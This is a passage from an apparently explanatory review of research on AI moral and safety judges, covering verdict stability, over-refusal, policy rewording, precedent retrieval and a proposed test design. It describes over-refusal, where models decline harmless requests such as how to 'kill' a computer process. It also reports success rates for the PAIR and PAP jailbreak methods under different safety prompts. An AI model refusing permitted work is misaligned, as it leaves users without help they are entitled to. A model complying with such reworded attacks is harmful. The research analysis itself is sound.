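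The first experiment used twelve cases from published research. Four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than them on any of the five tasks. The researchers prepared twelve unpublished cases for the second experiment, removing morally loaded language and burying the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the lay people at identifying the relevant features, and two of the three were also worse at weighing them. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

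The researchers call this a striking reversal, but the differences are modest. They estimated a score β for each model, with the lay answers at zero. Under their statistical model, the chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the lay answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude's score for identifying features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so its chance of winning fell from about 53% to 41%. The lay answers were better than typical ones because the researchers had picked the best of several for each case. Professional philosophers, added in the second experiment, did no better than the lay people on any task.

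The experiments differed in more than the highlighting. The first set of cases may have appeared in the models' training data, which would have made those cases easier. To isolate the effect of highlighting, the researchers would have needed to test the same cases with and without the loaded words and the clutter.

In the newer study, Kilov and colleagues (2026) do compare versions of the same case. They built MORPH-1K, the grid of moral cases described earlier, to test whether irrelevant material changes which features a model lists. They used five kinds of noise. Three were short stories before the case, with a negative, neutral or positive tone. The fourth was irrelevant detail within the case, including facts that could matter morally in other circumstances, and the fifth was an unrelated chat history. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally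 relevant features of each version.

To compare two lists, the researchers turned each feature into a list of numbers with a fixed program, as in the tests of story analogies. They looked for the closest match to each feature in the other list and averaged the results. For a list A from the clean case and a list B from the noisy one, the score is

S(A, B) = (1/|A|) · Σ max cos(a, b)

where the sum runs over the features a in A, and the maximum is over the features b in B. They also computed it in the other direction. A score of 1 would mean that every feature had a perfect match.

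The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, and every model's average was at least 0.16 above its own score for unrelated cases. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but their content stayed similar. A model with only half a billion parameters scored close to the level for unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

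These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 study removed the loaded words, while MORPH-1K tends to keep them because it used a dictionary of moral vocabulary to pick the clearest cases for its grid. Models might therefore find relevant facts among many irrelevant ones when moral words mark them, but miss some when those words are gone. The models in MORPH-1K are also about a year newer. Nobody has yet run them on the cases without loaded words, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from easier cases.

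The 2025 paper describes how people who write moral cases usually do part of the reader's work by leaving out irrelevant details, choosing verbs such as "steal" and "save", and ending on a clear dilemma. If a developer writes precedents this way, they would show a judge which facts matter, but the judge may later have to decide cases that lack these cues.

### Does a stable list mean a stable verdict?

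A model can list nearly the same features twice and still reach different verdicts. Suppose a judge lists ten features of the case where a nurse tells the night doctor about an overdose, and noise then leads it to drop the fact that the doctor can still save the patient. If the other nine features have matches at 0.88 and the missing one's nearest match is 0.58, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.85. That is still far above the level for unrelated cases, but the judge has lost the strongest reason for clearing the nurse.

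The same judge might also keep all ten features but give more weight to the patient's wish for secrecy after reading a sad story about betrayal. MORPH-1K would miss this because it collects neither weights nor verdicts. The MORPH-1K paper acknowledges that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, since a model that gave the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable. It also acknowledges that the changes in the number of features may reflect moral differences that its measure is too coarse to detect.

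An unstable list of considerations doesn't necessarily change the verdict either, because a judge can overlook a minor consideration and still decide correctly, so verdicts have to be tested separately.

### How often do verdicts flip?

The largest test of this kind used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had one model edit the posts without changing the underlying conflict. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided who was at fault. They could choose the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

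The researchers also varied the way they asked for a verdict. They did this on a smaller sample, and the last three rows of the table come from 100 unedited posts:

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edits: remove a sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one | 7.5% |
| Persuasion: add a line of self-blame, self-defence or other people's opinions, for example | 10.8% |
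| Point of view: retell the post in neutral first-person or third-person form | 24.3% |
| Ask for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Move the instructions into a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Give no instructions and infer the verdict from the model's free advice | 55.0% |

Some verdicts would have flipped without any edit, since models don't always give the same answer to the same post. When the researchers asked for a verdict on the same post three times, the answers varied for 8.3% of posts on average. They conclude that the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits is largely noise.

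That comparison is probably too lenient. They counted a flip when one new verdict differed from the majority of three earlier ones, which happens less often than any disagreement among three. If a model's answers vary between two verdicts, a single new verdict differs from the majority one-third to two-thirds as often as three verdicts disagree with each other, or roughly 3–6% of the time here. Surface edits therefore probably do cause some flips, perhaps two to five in every hundred verdicts. This is mostly reassuring, because an irrelevant detail seldom changes the verdict. However, one of the surface edits removed a whole sentence, and some of those sentences may have mattered to the verdict.

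The effect of point of view is much harder to dismiss. Third-person retellings flipped 27.3% of verdicts and first-person ones 21.3%, an average of 24.3%. For more than a third of the posts, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Some of these flips could be reasonable, since a narrator who asks "was I wrong?" gives one side of a story, whereas a third-person account seems to report agreed facts. The retellings also removed the forum's slang, and the models received instructions suited to each format. Changing the instructions alone flips over a fifth of verdicts, so the narrator's perspective may not account for the full 24.3%.

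The persuasion edits vary in how morally relevant they are. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator, so a judge may reasonably take it into account. Other people's disapproval is weaker evidence, but adding it produced the largest shift, raising the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Having the narrator defend their own behaviour changes nothing about what they did. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody, but three of the four blamed him after the editor replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

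A flip doesn't always reverse the advice, because a verdict can move from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault". Across all the edits to the posts, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, and 58% of those flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. That makes about 7% of all verdicts. Posts on which a model already wavered were the most likely to flip. Verdicts that blamed the other party were stable, with a flip rate of 8.9%, while verdicts that blamed no one were the least stable. (The paper gives both 30.2% and 54.0% for these.)

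The format of the question had the largest effect. The 55% in the last row should be read with some caution, because a model had to sort free-form advice into the five categories, and two people who did the same task agreed only 66% of the time. But moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the sample that varied the format.

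A developer who runs an AI judge normally uses one format for every case, so these flips would affect the whole set of labels rather than show up as inconsistency between cases. For example, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they gave the verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they had no instructions to judge.

### Which changes ought to matter?

A judge that never changed its verdict would pass every test of stability and be useless. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, therefore tested edits that psychologists expect to influence people. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule, such as "do not kill", for the sake of a good result. They then made up to three new versions of each:

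- **Consequences.** The new version spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, with a phrase like "to prevent greater loss of life".
- **Emotion.** It describes the suffering vividly, for instance by mentioning terrified screams.
- **Relationship.** It replaces strangers with people close to the person who must decide, so that "hostages" becomes "your family".

Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, in three question formats and with the options in both orders. This averages out much of the sensitivity to format that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found. For each edit, the researchers measured

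shift = p(break the rule | new version) − p(break the rule | original)

Most shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15, and nearly all were towards breaking the rule. A shift of 0.10 reverses a model's usual answer if the model goes from breaking the rule 45% of the time to 55%, but not if it goes from 20% to 30%. A model's original tendency to follow rules made little difference to the size of its shift.

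Only the relationship edit clearly changes a morally relevant fact, and philosophers disagree about how much that fact should count. Many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers, while a strict utilitarian would weigh both equally. The other two edits mostly add emphasis. If the original already says that killing a gang leader is the only way to save the hostages, a phrase about preventing greater loss of life adds little information. But on average, the models' judgments shifted most when the edit spelled out the consequences.

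The 132 people surveyed reacted differently. Changing the relationship had the largest effect (0.122), followed by emotion (0.105) and consequences (0.083). Sauter and Schirmer also found that a model's verdicts could match people's on the original dilemmas without shifting as theirs did after the edits. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65% of the originals, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.28 for relationships and 0.50 for emotion. The survey covered just 20 dilemmas, so a correlation below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance.

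The researchers acknowledge that the study has no control edits, meaning changes that plainly should not affect the verdict. Without them, we can't tell whether a model's verdict shifted in response to a moral consideration or would have shifted after almost any dramatic addition.

### The same verdict for a different reason

An AI judge can also agree with people but give different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and seven models to judge 500 moral questions from ETHICS and give a reason for each judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of the human annotators on 88–89% of the questions.

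The models' reasons matched people's less well, especially on items about duties and excuses. In one item, one person asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and another replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, because stealing a car doesn't affect how one pays a toll, while every model gave "morally wrong" as its main reason. Across all items of this type, people's most common classification was "irrelevant", at 37.9%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

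A new case would show the difference. Suppose the driver says, "No, because the toll on this car is prepaid, though I stole the car." This is a good excuse in answer to the question about cash. A judge that checks whether the excuse is relevant would accept it, but one that reacts to the theft would reject it again. If the original exchange were a precedent, both judges would get it right but extend it differently.

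These comparisons need caution because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues stress, and because people also often disagreed with each other about reasons. When people chose moral principles for the duty items, the average overlap between two people's choices was 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than the 0.235 between people and models. The 57% is more informative than these overlap figures because it shows a consistent lean in one direction. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found a related pattern in advice on real dilemmas, where models agreed with people when most people agreed with each other but relied on a narrower set of values.

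Over-refusal is a simpler case of a reaction to loaded words. A chatbot over-refuses when it declines a harmless request because the wording sounds dangerous. XSTest, a collection of prompts for detecting this, includes questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. Refusing to help isn't quite the same as giving a verdict on somebody's conduct, but it involves a similar judgment about what is acceptable. Kilov and colleagues cite older evidence about verdicts, a 2022 paper in which Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman reversed models' ethical verdicts through simple rewording that kept the moral content the same.

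### When the wording of the rules changes

In all these experiments the researchers changed the case or the question. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, kept the case the same and reworded the policy that the judge applies. This is closer to judging by precedent, because a policy, like a precedent, guides the judge's decision. The judges read records of what AI agents had done, such as running code or handling money, and decided whether each agent's behaviour was safe under a written policy.

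Some rewrites were meant to preserve the policy's meaning. They rearranged sentences, replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the meaning in six respects, including the policy's scope and exceptions. A separate pair of policies covered the same risks but differed in strictness, so the verdicts were supposed to change.

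Some judges gave different verdicts even when the researchers repeated exactly the same prompt. Weng and colleagues therefore subtracted this rate, which they call jitter:

excess flips = flips after a rewrite − flips when nothing changes

A negative result means that the judge changed its verdict less often after a rewrite than after plain repetition:

| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
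|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The first four are small, cheap models, and three of them changed more verdicts after equivalent rewrites than chance would explain. Moving the exceptions caused the most excess flips for Claude and DeepSeek, while rearranging sentences caused the most for Gemini, at 10.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no excess flips.

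In Weng and colleagues' study, switching to the lenient policy flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, several times as many as any equivalent rewrite did. All but one of those flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. The judges were clearly following the content of the policy, so the figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that judges respond to meaningless rewrites and real changes of policy "with comparable strength". The smaller judges were also following the policy's wording to some extent, which is a real fault but milder than the one they report.

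The researchers also rate GPT-5.6 Sol as fragile because 31% of its flips occurred on clear cases after equivalent rewrites. That figure is a share of the flips, not of all verdicts. The model's verdicts changed no more often after a rewrite than after plain repetition, so these flips may just be random variation. This result gives some reason to think that a more capable judge is less sensitive to how a policy is phrased, though it comes from only one model.

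The smaller judges' errors were hard to predict. Any two judges had few flipped cases in common. When the researchers repeated the test with a different policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest excess flips of the four small judges to the most. Adding version numbers and review committee notes to the policy also flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts before correction for jitter, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". The additions contained no new rule, but they may have made the policy look stricter.

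## What happens when AI judges are given precedents?

AI judges often become more accurate when researchers give them past cases instead of written rules, or add solved examples to a question. But researchers can't tell from a higher score how a judge used the cases. If most new cases deserve the same verdict as the past cases they resemble, a judge that copies the verdicts of similar-looking cases will also score well. To detect such a judge, researchers would have to include near disanalogies, cases that resemble a precedent but lack the facts that decided it. None of the studies below did this with moral precedents, and most concern comment moderation, chatbot safety or the quality of answers.

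### Past decisions in place of written rules

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) uses past decisions to settle new cases. A program first retrieves past cases whose text resembles the new case. The judge, which can be a person or a language model, then marks each retrieved case as relevant or irrelevant. The most common verdict among the relevant cases becomes the verdict on the new case.

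The first version of the study had a moral task and a comment moderation task. The moral cases came from AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the community's verdict counted as correct. On these cases, a language model that used past cases was 25 percentage points more accurate than one that used written rules. This is the most direct evidence in this section about AI judges with moral precedents, but it only compares using past cases with using written rules. A judge that copied the verdicts of similar-looking posts might have gained just as much.

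The 2025 revision dropped the moral task, kept comment moderation and added toxicity ratings. For moderation, the judge decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and the moderators' actual decisions counted as correct. For toxicity, it rated social media posts from 1 to 5 and had to match the average rating of a particular group of people. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which gained this much from using past cases instead of written rules:

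| Task | Group or community | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | People who have seen toxic posts but never been a target | 23.6 |
| Toxicity | People who have been a target | 20.8 |
| Moderation | Coronavirus | 23.9 |
| Moderation | Games | 32.9 |
| Moderation | AmItheAsshole | 10.6 (not significant) |

People who followed the same procedure gained 16 to 23 points in the first four groups and had no significant gain in the fifth.

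In this version, the AmItheAsshole task was about removing comments, not about who was at fault. If precedents had no real effect, a difference of 10.6 points or more would still appear about 23% of the time, so the result neither establishes nor rules out a gain. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents had less to clarify in this community because its moderators were lenient even in ambiguous cases, such as stories that were probably made up.

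Past decisions contain information that written rules leave out, such as how strictly moderators enforce the rules or how high a group tends to rate an ordinary insult. A judge can benefit from this information without knowing why the moderators removed any particular comment.

### Did the model choose the right precedents?

For each new comment, the program retrieved the fifteen past comments with the most similar text. The model then considered each one separately, along with the moderator's decision on it. Its instructions defined a relevant decision as one where the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment". Chen and Zhang didn't ask the model whether the reason for the past decision also applied to the new comment, so a model that took the instructions literally would have matched comments by surface similarity.

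Chen and Zhang compared the model's choices with two reference lines. The lower line shows the result of accepting every retrieved case and following the majority. The upper line shows the result of always picking the best case available, which gives the correct verdict whenever at least one retrieved case has it. A model that can recognise relevant precedents should beat the lower line. The paper plots both lines but reports no test of whether the model beats the lower one, which is the comparison that matters most for surface matching.

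The upper line is a weak standard when the only possible verdicts are "keep" and "remove". If each retrieved case independently had an even chance of having the correct verdict, all fifteen would be wrong only about once in 33,000 times. Any case with the correct verdict also counts as a good choice, even if the moderators decided it for an unrelated reason. A model could therefore come close to this line without using the relevant features.

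The procedure's rule for ties is another reason for doubt. If two verdicts are equally common, the procedure uses the verdict of the most similar case. If the model rejects every retrieved case, the procedure treats them all as tied and again uses the verdict of the most similar one. So when only one case is retrieved, it decides the verdict whether or not the model accepts it.

The four disclosure precedents show how this could work. Suppose the new case is the nurse who reports the overdose, and the program ranks the precedents from most to least similar: the nurse who gossips, the porter who sells a photograph, the clerk who passes on the message and the accountant who shows the memo. The correct verdict on the new case is "acceptable".

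| Cases retrieved | Judge accepts every case | Judge accepts only disclosures that prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong (no case accepted, so the nearest decides) |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong (no case accepted, so the nearest decides) |
| 3 | Wrong (two votes to one) | Acceptable |
| 4 | Wrong (a tie, so the nearest decides) | Acceptable |

Even a judge that applies the precedents perfectly condemns the nurse when the program retrieves only one or two cases, because the first two it retrieves both come from the hospital. The retrieval step creates this coverage gap, since the full set contains suitable precedents.

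Chen and Zhang found that accuracy became unpredictable when the retrieval window held only one or three cases. They simulated these smaller windows by discarding the model's more distant choices. Accuracy levelled off at three cases for one group and five for another, while for Games it was still rising at ten. To explain the unpredictability, they suggest that a slight change in the similarity ranking can push a relevant precedent out of a small window, and that the nearest cases may be mostly "similar but less relevant". The second explanation is close to surface matching, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not examine which cases caused the errors.

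Accuracy also did not differ significantly between neighbouring window sizes, including one case and three. With one case, text similarity alone decides the verdict, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model's judgments of relevance added anything. However, the people in the study judged only ten to thirty comments per community, and such small samples may have hidden a real difference.

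Another comparison suggests that people, at least, gained little from reading the precedents. After marking the relevant ones, participants also gave their own verdict, which didn't have to follow them. In the four groups where the precedents' majority verdict had beaten the written rules, participants' own verdicts were not significantly better than the rules. In AmItheAsshole, only participants' own verdicts were significantly better than the rules, by 20 points. Chen and Zhang could not run this comparison on the language model because the precedents would not all fit in its prompt, so their results provide little evidence about an AI judge that reads several precedents at once and then decides for itself.

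### Solved examples for moral questions

Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, tested models that do read several examples at once. They compared ten ways of prompting four models from 2025, and two of these differ mainly in whether the prompt contains five solved examples. The models answered three sets of moral questions:

- **ETHICS** asks whether conduct in a short scenario is acceptable.
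- **Scruples** uses longer conflicts from AmItheAsshole. The model must say whether the author, the other party, everybody or nobody is at fault, or that it needs more information.
- **ETHICS-Contrast** consists of 200 minimal pairs that Thomas and colleagues made from ETHICS. The small edit should change the verdict in 100 pairs and leave it alone in the other 100.

In one minimal pair, someone puts shampoo in a woman's coffee, and in the edited version the shampoo becomes sugar. In another, someone lights a cigarette while getting into a taxi, and then while leaving it. The table shows accuracy without examples and with five:

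| | ETHICS | Scruples | ETHICS-Contrast, edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% → 95.2% | 50.3% → 53.5% | 94.5% → 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7% → 93.9% | 54.6% → 57.1% | 91.0% → 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% → 91.2% | 34.8% → 47.3% | 92.5% → 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 87.7% → 91.9% | 49.3% → 58.7% | 91.5% → 91.0% |
| Average | 92.2% → 93.1% | 47.3% → 54.2% | 92.4% → 92.5% |

The examples helped by about seven points on Scruples, by about one on ETHICS and hardly at all on the edited cases. A model has the most to learn about the labels on Scruples, because general moral knowledge can't tell it how readily a Reddit forum blames everybody or asks for more information. Thomas and colleagues also tested a prompt that included brief reasoning. When they limited Claude's examples in that prompt to cases where only one party was at fault, its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 62.9%.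 This fits the idea that the examples partly taught the range of possible answers.

The minimal pairs are the best test here of whether a small but decisive fact changes a model's answer. The reported accuracy appears to combine both kinds of pair, so a model that got every original right but never changed its answer after an edit would score 50%. All four models scored above 90% both with and without examples, so they responded correctly to most of the edits that mattered either way. If the examples had helped the models identify which features decide a case, scores should have risen, though there was little room for improvement. GPT-4.1's largest gain, two points, amounts to four cases.

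Adding brief reasoning to the prompt gives similar results. With this prompt, five examples raised Gemini's accuracy on Scruples from 31.7% to 60.0%, but the four models' average on the edited cases fell by one point, or two cases per model. So examples can greatly improve a model's accuracy on a task without making it more sensitive to small changes in the facts.

Thomas and colleagues warn that the examples came from the same datasets as the questions, although no question was also used as an example. The examples may have helped by showing the models each dataset's typical style and labels, and they might help less with unfamiliar kinds of cases. A developer's precedents are less likely to help if, like the complaints about hospital staff, they come from a different source than the cases the judge will decide.

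Surface matching was also unlikely to occur often in the experiment, because every question in a dataset came with the same five examples and most questions probably closely resembled none of them. A judge that receives the most similar precedent for each case is more exposed to the copying effect. The small effect of examples in ProMoral-Bench is therefore not evidence that retrieved precedents are safe.

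### Cases compared with long safety rules

A chatbot deciding whether to answer a dangerous request also has to apply general guidance to a particular case. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared three prompts for this task. The first contained no safety instructions. The second contained a long code of safety rules, and the model had to cite the relevant ones before it answered. The third contained a few simple principles, such as reflecting well on social norms and the law, together with illustrative cases.

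The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded under PAIR and PAP, two methods of rewording a request so that a model will comply. Lower rates are better.

| Model | Attack | No instructions | Long rules | Simple principles and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | PAIR | 44.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| | PAP | 19.4% | 62.3% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | PAIR | 33.6% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
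| | PAP | 39.3% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| | PAP | 48.7% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

The prompt with cases beat the prompt with long rules every time, by 3 to 12 points. But attacks on the smaller Llama model succeeded far more often with either prompt than with no instructions. Only Deepthought, which was built to reason before it answers, clearly benefited from either prompt.

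These figures don't isolate the effect of the cases, because the two prompts also differ in the length of their rules. Jin and colleagues think a detailed code makes a model concentrate on the hazards it lists and neglect the rest. If so, replacing the code with the simple principles might have produced the whole improvement, even without the cases. They did not report results for a prompt with the simple principles and no cases, which would have settled this. They later trained models on reasoning about cases, but the prompt comparison is closer to giving a judge precedents to read.

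The long rules also made the models less helpful on XSTest, the collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules led the models to focus on words like "eliminate". Written rules can therefore encourage surface matching too, so a developer can't avoid it just by replacing precedents with rules.

### A precedent for every image

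In *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025) used precedents to filter images. A judge had to say whether an image broke any of eleven policies on topics such as violence, deception and spam. Each precedent contained an image, a caption, a verdict, the relevant policy and a short reason. The precedents were drawn from a set of only sixteen images per policy, and a program retrieved the one most similar to the new image.

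Yang and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge catches most violations and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o scored 0.584 with all eleven policies in its prompt and 0.726 with retrieved precedents instead. Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 0.569 to 0.691.

Much of this gain seems to come from finding the right policy. Precedents raised GPT-4o's score by 0.142 when it had to consider all eleven policies, but by only 0.059, from 0.712 to 0.771, when it had to consider one at a time. They helped most on policies such as health and spam, where a model may not recognise an image as a violation, and slightly lowered the score for sexual content. Similarity is a good guide to which policy applies, because the policies are largely defined by topic, but it is less reliable for judging whether a nurse's disclosure was justified.

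Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the precedents to see which parts affected the performance of LLaVA, a smaller model. When the program matched captions, complete precedents raised F1 by 0.170, and precedents without the reasons raised it by 0.154. Matching images instead of captions, with everything else the same, increased the gain to 0.214. (These gains are larger than LLaVA's gain in the main results, probably because the setup differed, so only comparisons among them are informative.) Switching from captions to images therefore made more difference than including the reasons.

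We would expect that pattern if the judge relied on resemblance, but also if the reasons were redundant. For example, one precedent shows a pill bottle with the word "Drugs" on it, and the stated reason is that this suggests a connection to drug use, which adds little to the image and the policy. A useful test would be a pharmacy's safety poster with the same bottle, where the picture is similar but the reason no longer applies.

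### What else could explain the gains and errors?

A set of precedents also shows a judge how often each verdict occurs, and the judge may copy that proportion. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this with a small Llama model that judged answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers the same and changed the four examples in the judge's prompt. When one or two of the examples said "yes", the judge accepted about as many answers as human annotators did. When three said "yes", it accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset, compared with 56.5% for the annotators. It wrongly accepted 66 answers out of 200 and wrongly rejected seven. In a second dataset, it accepted 83%, compared with 63.5% for the annotators.

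The effect went only one way, since a set with three "no" examples didn't make the judge stricter. Ahmad and colleagues suggest the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so that extra "yes" examples reinforced the tendency while extra "no" examples had to overcome it. They tested only one set skewed each way, and the set skewed towards "yes" also had a different mix of questions. The direction of the effect may well depend on the judge and the task.

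GPT-4.1 showed no such effect on ETHICS. When Thomas and colleagues gave it examples that were all "unacceptable" or all "acceptable", its accuracy fell by only about one point, and its verdicts did not move towards the label in the examples. The two studies used different models and different tasks, so we can't tell which difference explains the result. A developer whose precedents are skewed towards one verdict should at least check for the effect, especially if the judge is a small model.

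The choice of examples can also matter more than the method being tested. Ahmad and colleagues tried five different examples, one at a time, and the measured accuracy on one dataset ranged from 53% to 71%. Part of this variation comes from the model that answered the questions, which saw the same example as the judge. Still, ProMoral-Bench used one fixed set of five examples per dataset, so a different set might have changed its smaller gains and losses.

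An example can also show a judge how to use a scale. In the toxicity task, the model with written rules had to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, while past ratings showed how a group used those numbers. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions with four candidate answers each. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10 and picked the best one 71.7% of the time. With one scored example of a good answer, its accuracy was 72.4%, whether the example came from the same category of question or a different one.

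If the judge had been applying a lesson from a similar case, an example from the same category should have helped more. Lail and Markham conclude that the example anchors the scale in general. The evidence is thin, because both gains are only 0.7 points and the margin of error on the baseline is 2.1. The categories, such as mathematics and safety, are also broad, so two questions in the same category may have little in common. A one-sentence description of what to look for in each category helped more than an example of a good answer, raising accuracy to 74.7%.

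Their largest gain from a single technique came from having the model score each answer eight times and averaging the scores, which raised accuracy to 81.5% without any examples. Averaging may explain some of the gains in Case Law Grounding, where the model made fifteen judgments per comment and took a vote when it had precedents, but made only one judgment when it had rules. The fifteen judgments concerned different precedents, so the vote isn't the same as averaging repeated scores, but it may cancel out random errors in a similar way.

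Finally, a judge may reach the right verdict from its training alone. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on ETHICS with no examples and 94.3% with five examples, all of acceptable conduct. Such examples can't show what separates acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct, so nearly all of the model's accuracy must come from its training. That training could also make precedents look more influential than they are. In Case Law Grounding, the model was given the past decision before it judged relevance. If it already favored removing a comment, it could treat past removals as relevant and reject the other cases, much as people in the defamation experiment adjusted an analogy to suit the verdict they wanted. This can't easily explain a gain of 20 or 30 points over written rules, unless the rules made the model worse. That remains possible, because Chen and Zhang did not test the model without either rules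 or cases.

None of these studies has isolated the effect of a precedent's decisive fact on the AI judge's verdicts. To do so, researchers would have to change that fact while keeping the topic, wording, mix of verdicts and number of judgments the same. They would also need the judge's verdict on each new case without any precedent, to see whether the precedent changed it.

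## How can a test separate analogical reasoning from word matching?

To test how a judge uses precedents, researchers can vary surface similarity and morally relevant similarity independently. We know of no full test of this kind on AI judges with moral precedents, so the design below borrows from experiments on refund requests, reading comprehension and the grading of answers. It uses the disclosure cases as its example.

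### Two precedents and one new case

Each item in the test gives the judge two precedents with opposite verdicts and then a new case. Suppose the precedents are the nurse who gossips about a patient's diagnosis ("wrong") and the clerk who passes on the message about a planned assault ("acceptable"). The new case can resemble either precedent in its setting and wording, and it can resemble either one in the facts that decide it:

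| | Setting and wording like the gossiping nurse | Setting and wording like the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding facts like the gossiping nurse (correct verdict: wrong)** | A porter sells a photograph of a patient | An office worker reads a colleague's messages aloud for fun |
| **Deciding facts like the clerk (correct verdict: acceptable)** | A nurse tells the night doctor about an overdose | An accountant shows an auditor a memo that proves fraud |

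Researchers would write 50 items for each of the four combinations, 200 in all. The porter and the accountant are agreement items. Their wording and deciding facts match the same precedent, so a judge that only matches words gets them right. The overdose and the messages read aloud are conflict items. Each resembles one precedent in wording (a near disanalogy) and the other in its deciding facts (a far analogy), so matching words gives the wrong verdict. Sourati and colleagues crossed the same two kinds of likeness in their story test, but used shared proverbs where this test uses morally relevant features.

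The hospital precedent should be the wrongful one in half of the items and the acceptable one in the other half. If it were always wrongful, a judge that disapproves of disclosures in hospitals would look like a word matcher. The test also needs other settings, such as schools and banks, and should vary the order of the precedents, since some models favour the latest label.

### People check the items first

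Before any AI judge sees the items, one group of people reads the cases without their verdicts and lists the facts that count for or against each disclosure. They then choose the precedent that shares the new case's deciding facts. A second group rates only how similar the settings and wording are. The researchers might keep an item if at least four out of five people in the first group choose the intended precedent.

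If the researchers looked at the judge's answers before deciding which features were morally relevant, they could easily persuade themselves that a feature it had ignored was never relevant. Similarly, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that editing test items while watching a model's output biases the items towards that model's quirks.

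Checking every item by hand is slow, but researchers can check a sample of any routine edits. Kilov and colleagues had two experts review the details that a model had added to the study's moral cases. After 30 cases, the experts agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

### A deliberately shallow rule

The test also needs a rule that we know to be shallow, for comparison with the judge. A nearest-neighbour rule finds the precedent most similar to the new case and copies its verdict. The simplest version measures similarity by word overlap:

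overlap = words that appear in both texts / different words that appear in either text

If we ignore small words such as "the", the new case "A nurse tells the night doctor about a patient's overdose" shares three words (nurse, tells, patient) with "A nurse tells friends about a patient's diagnosis". The two sentences contain eight different words, so the overlap is 3/8, or about 0.38. The new case shares one word out of ten with "A clerk tells the police about a planned assault", so that overlap is 0.10. The rule therefore copies the verdict from the gossip case and labels the nurse's report to the doctor as wrong.

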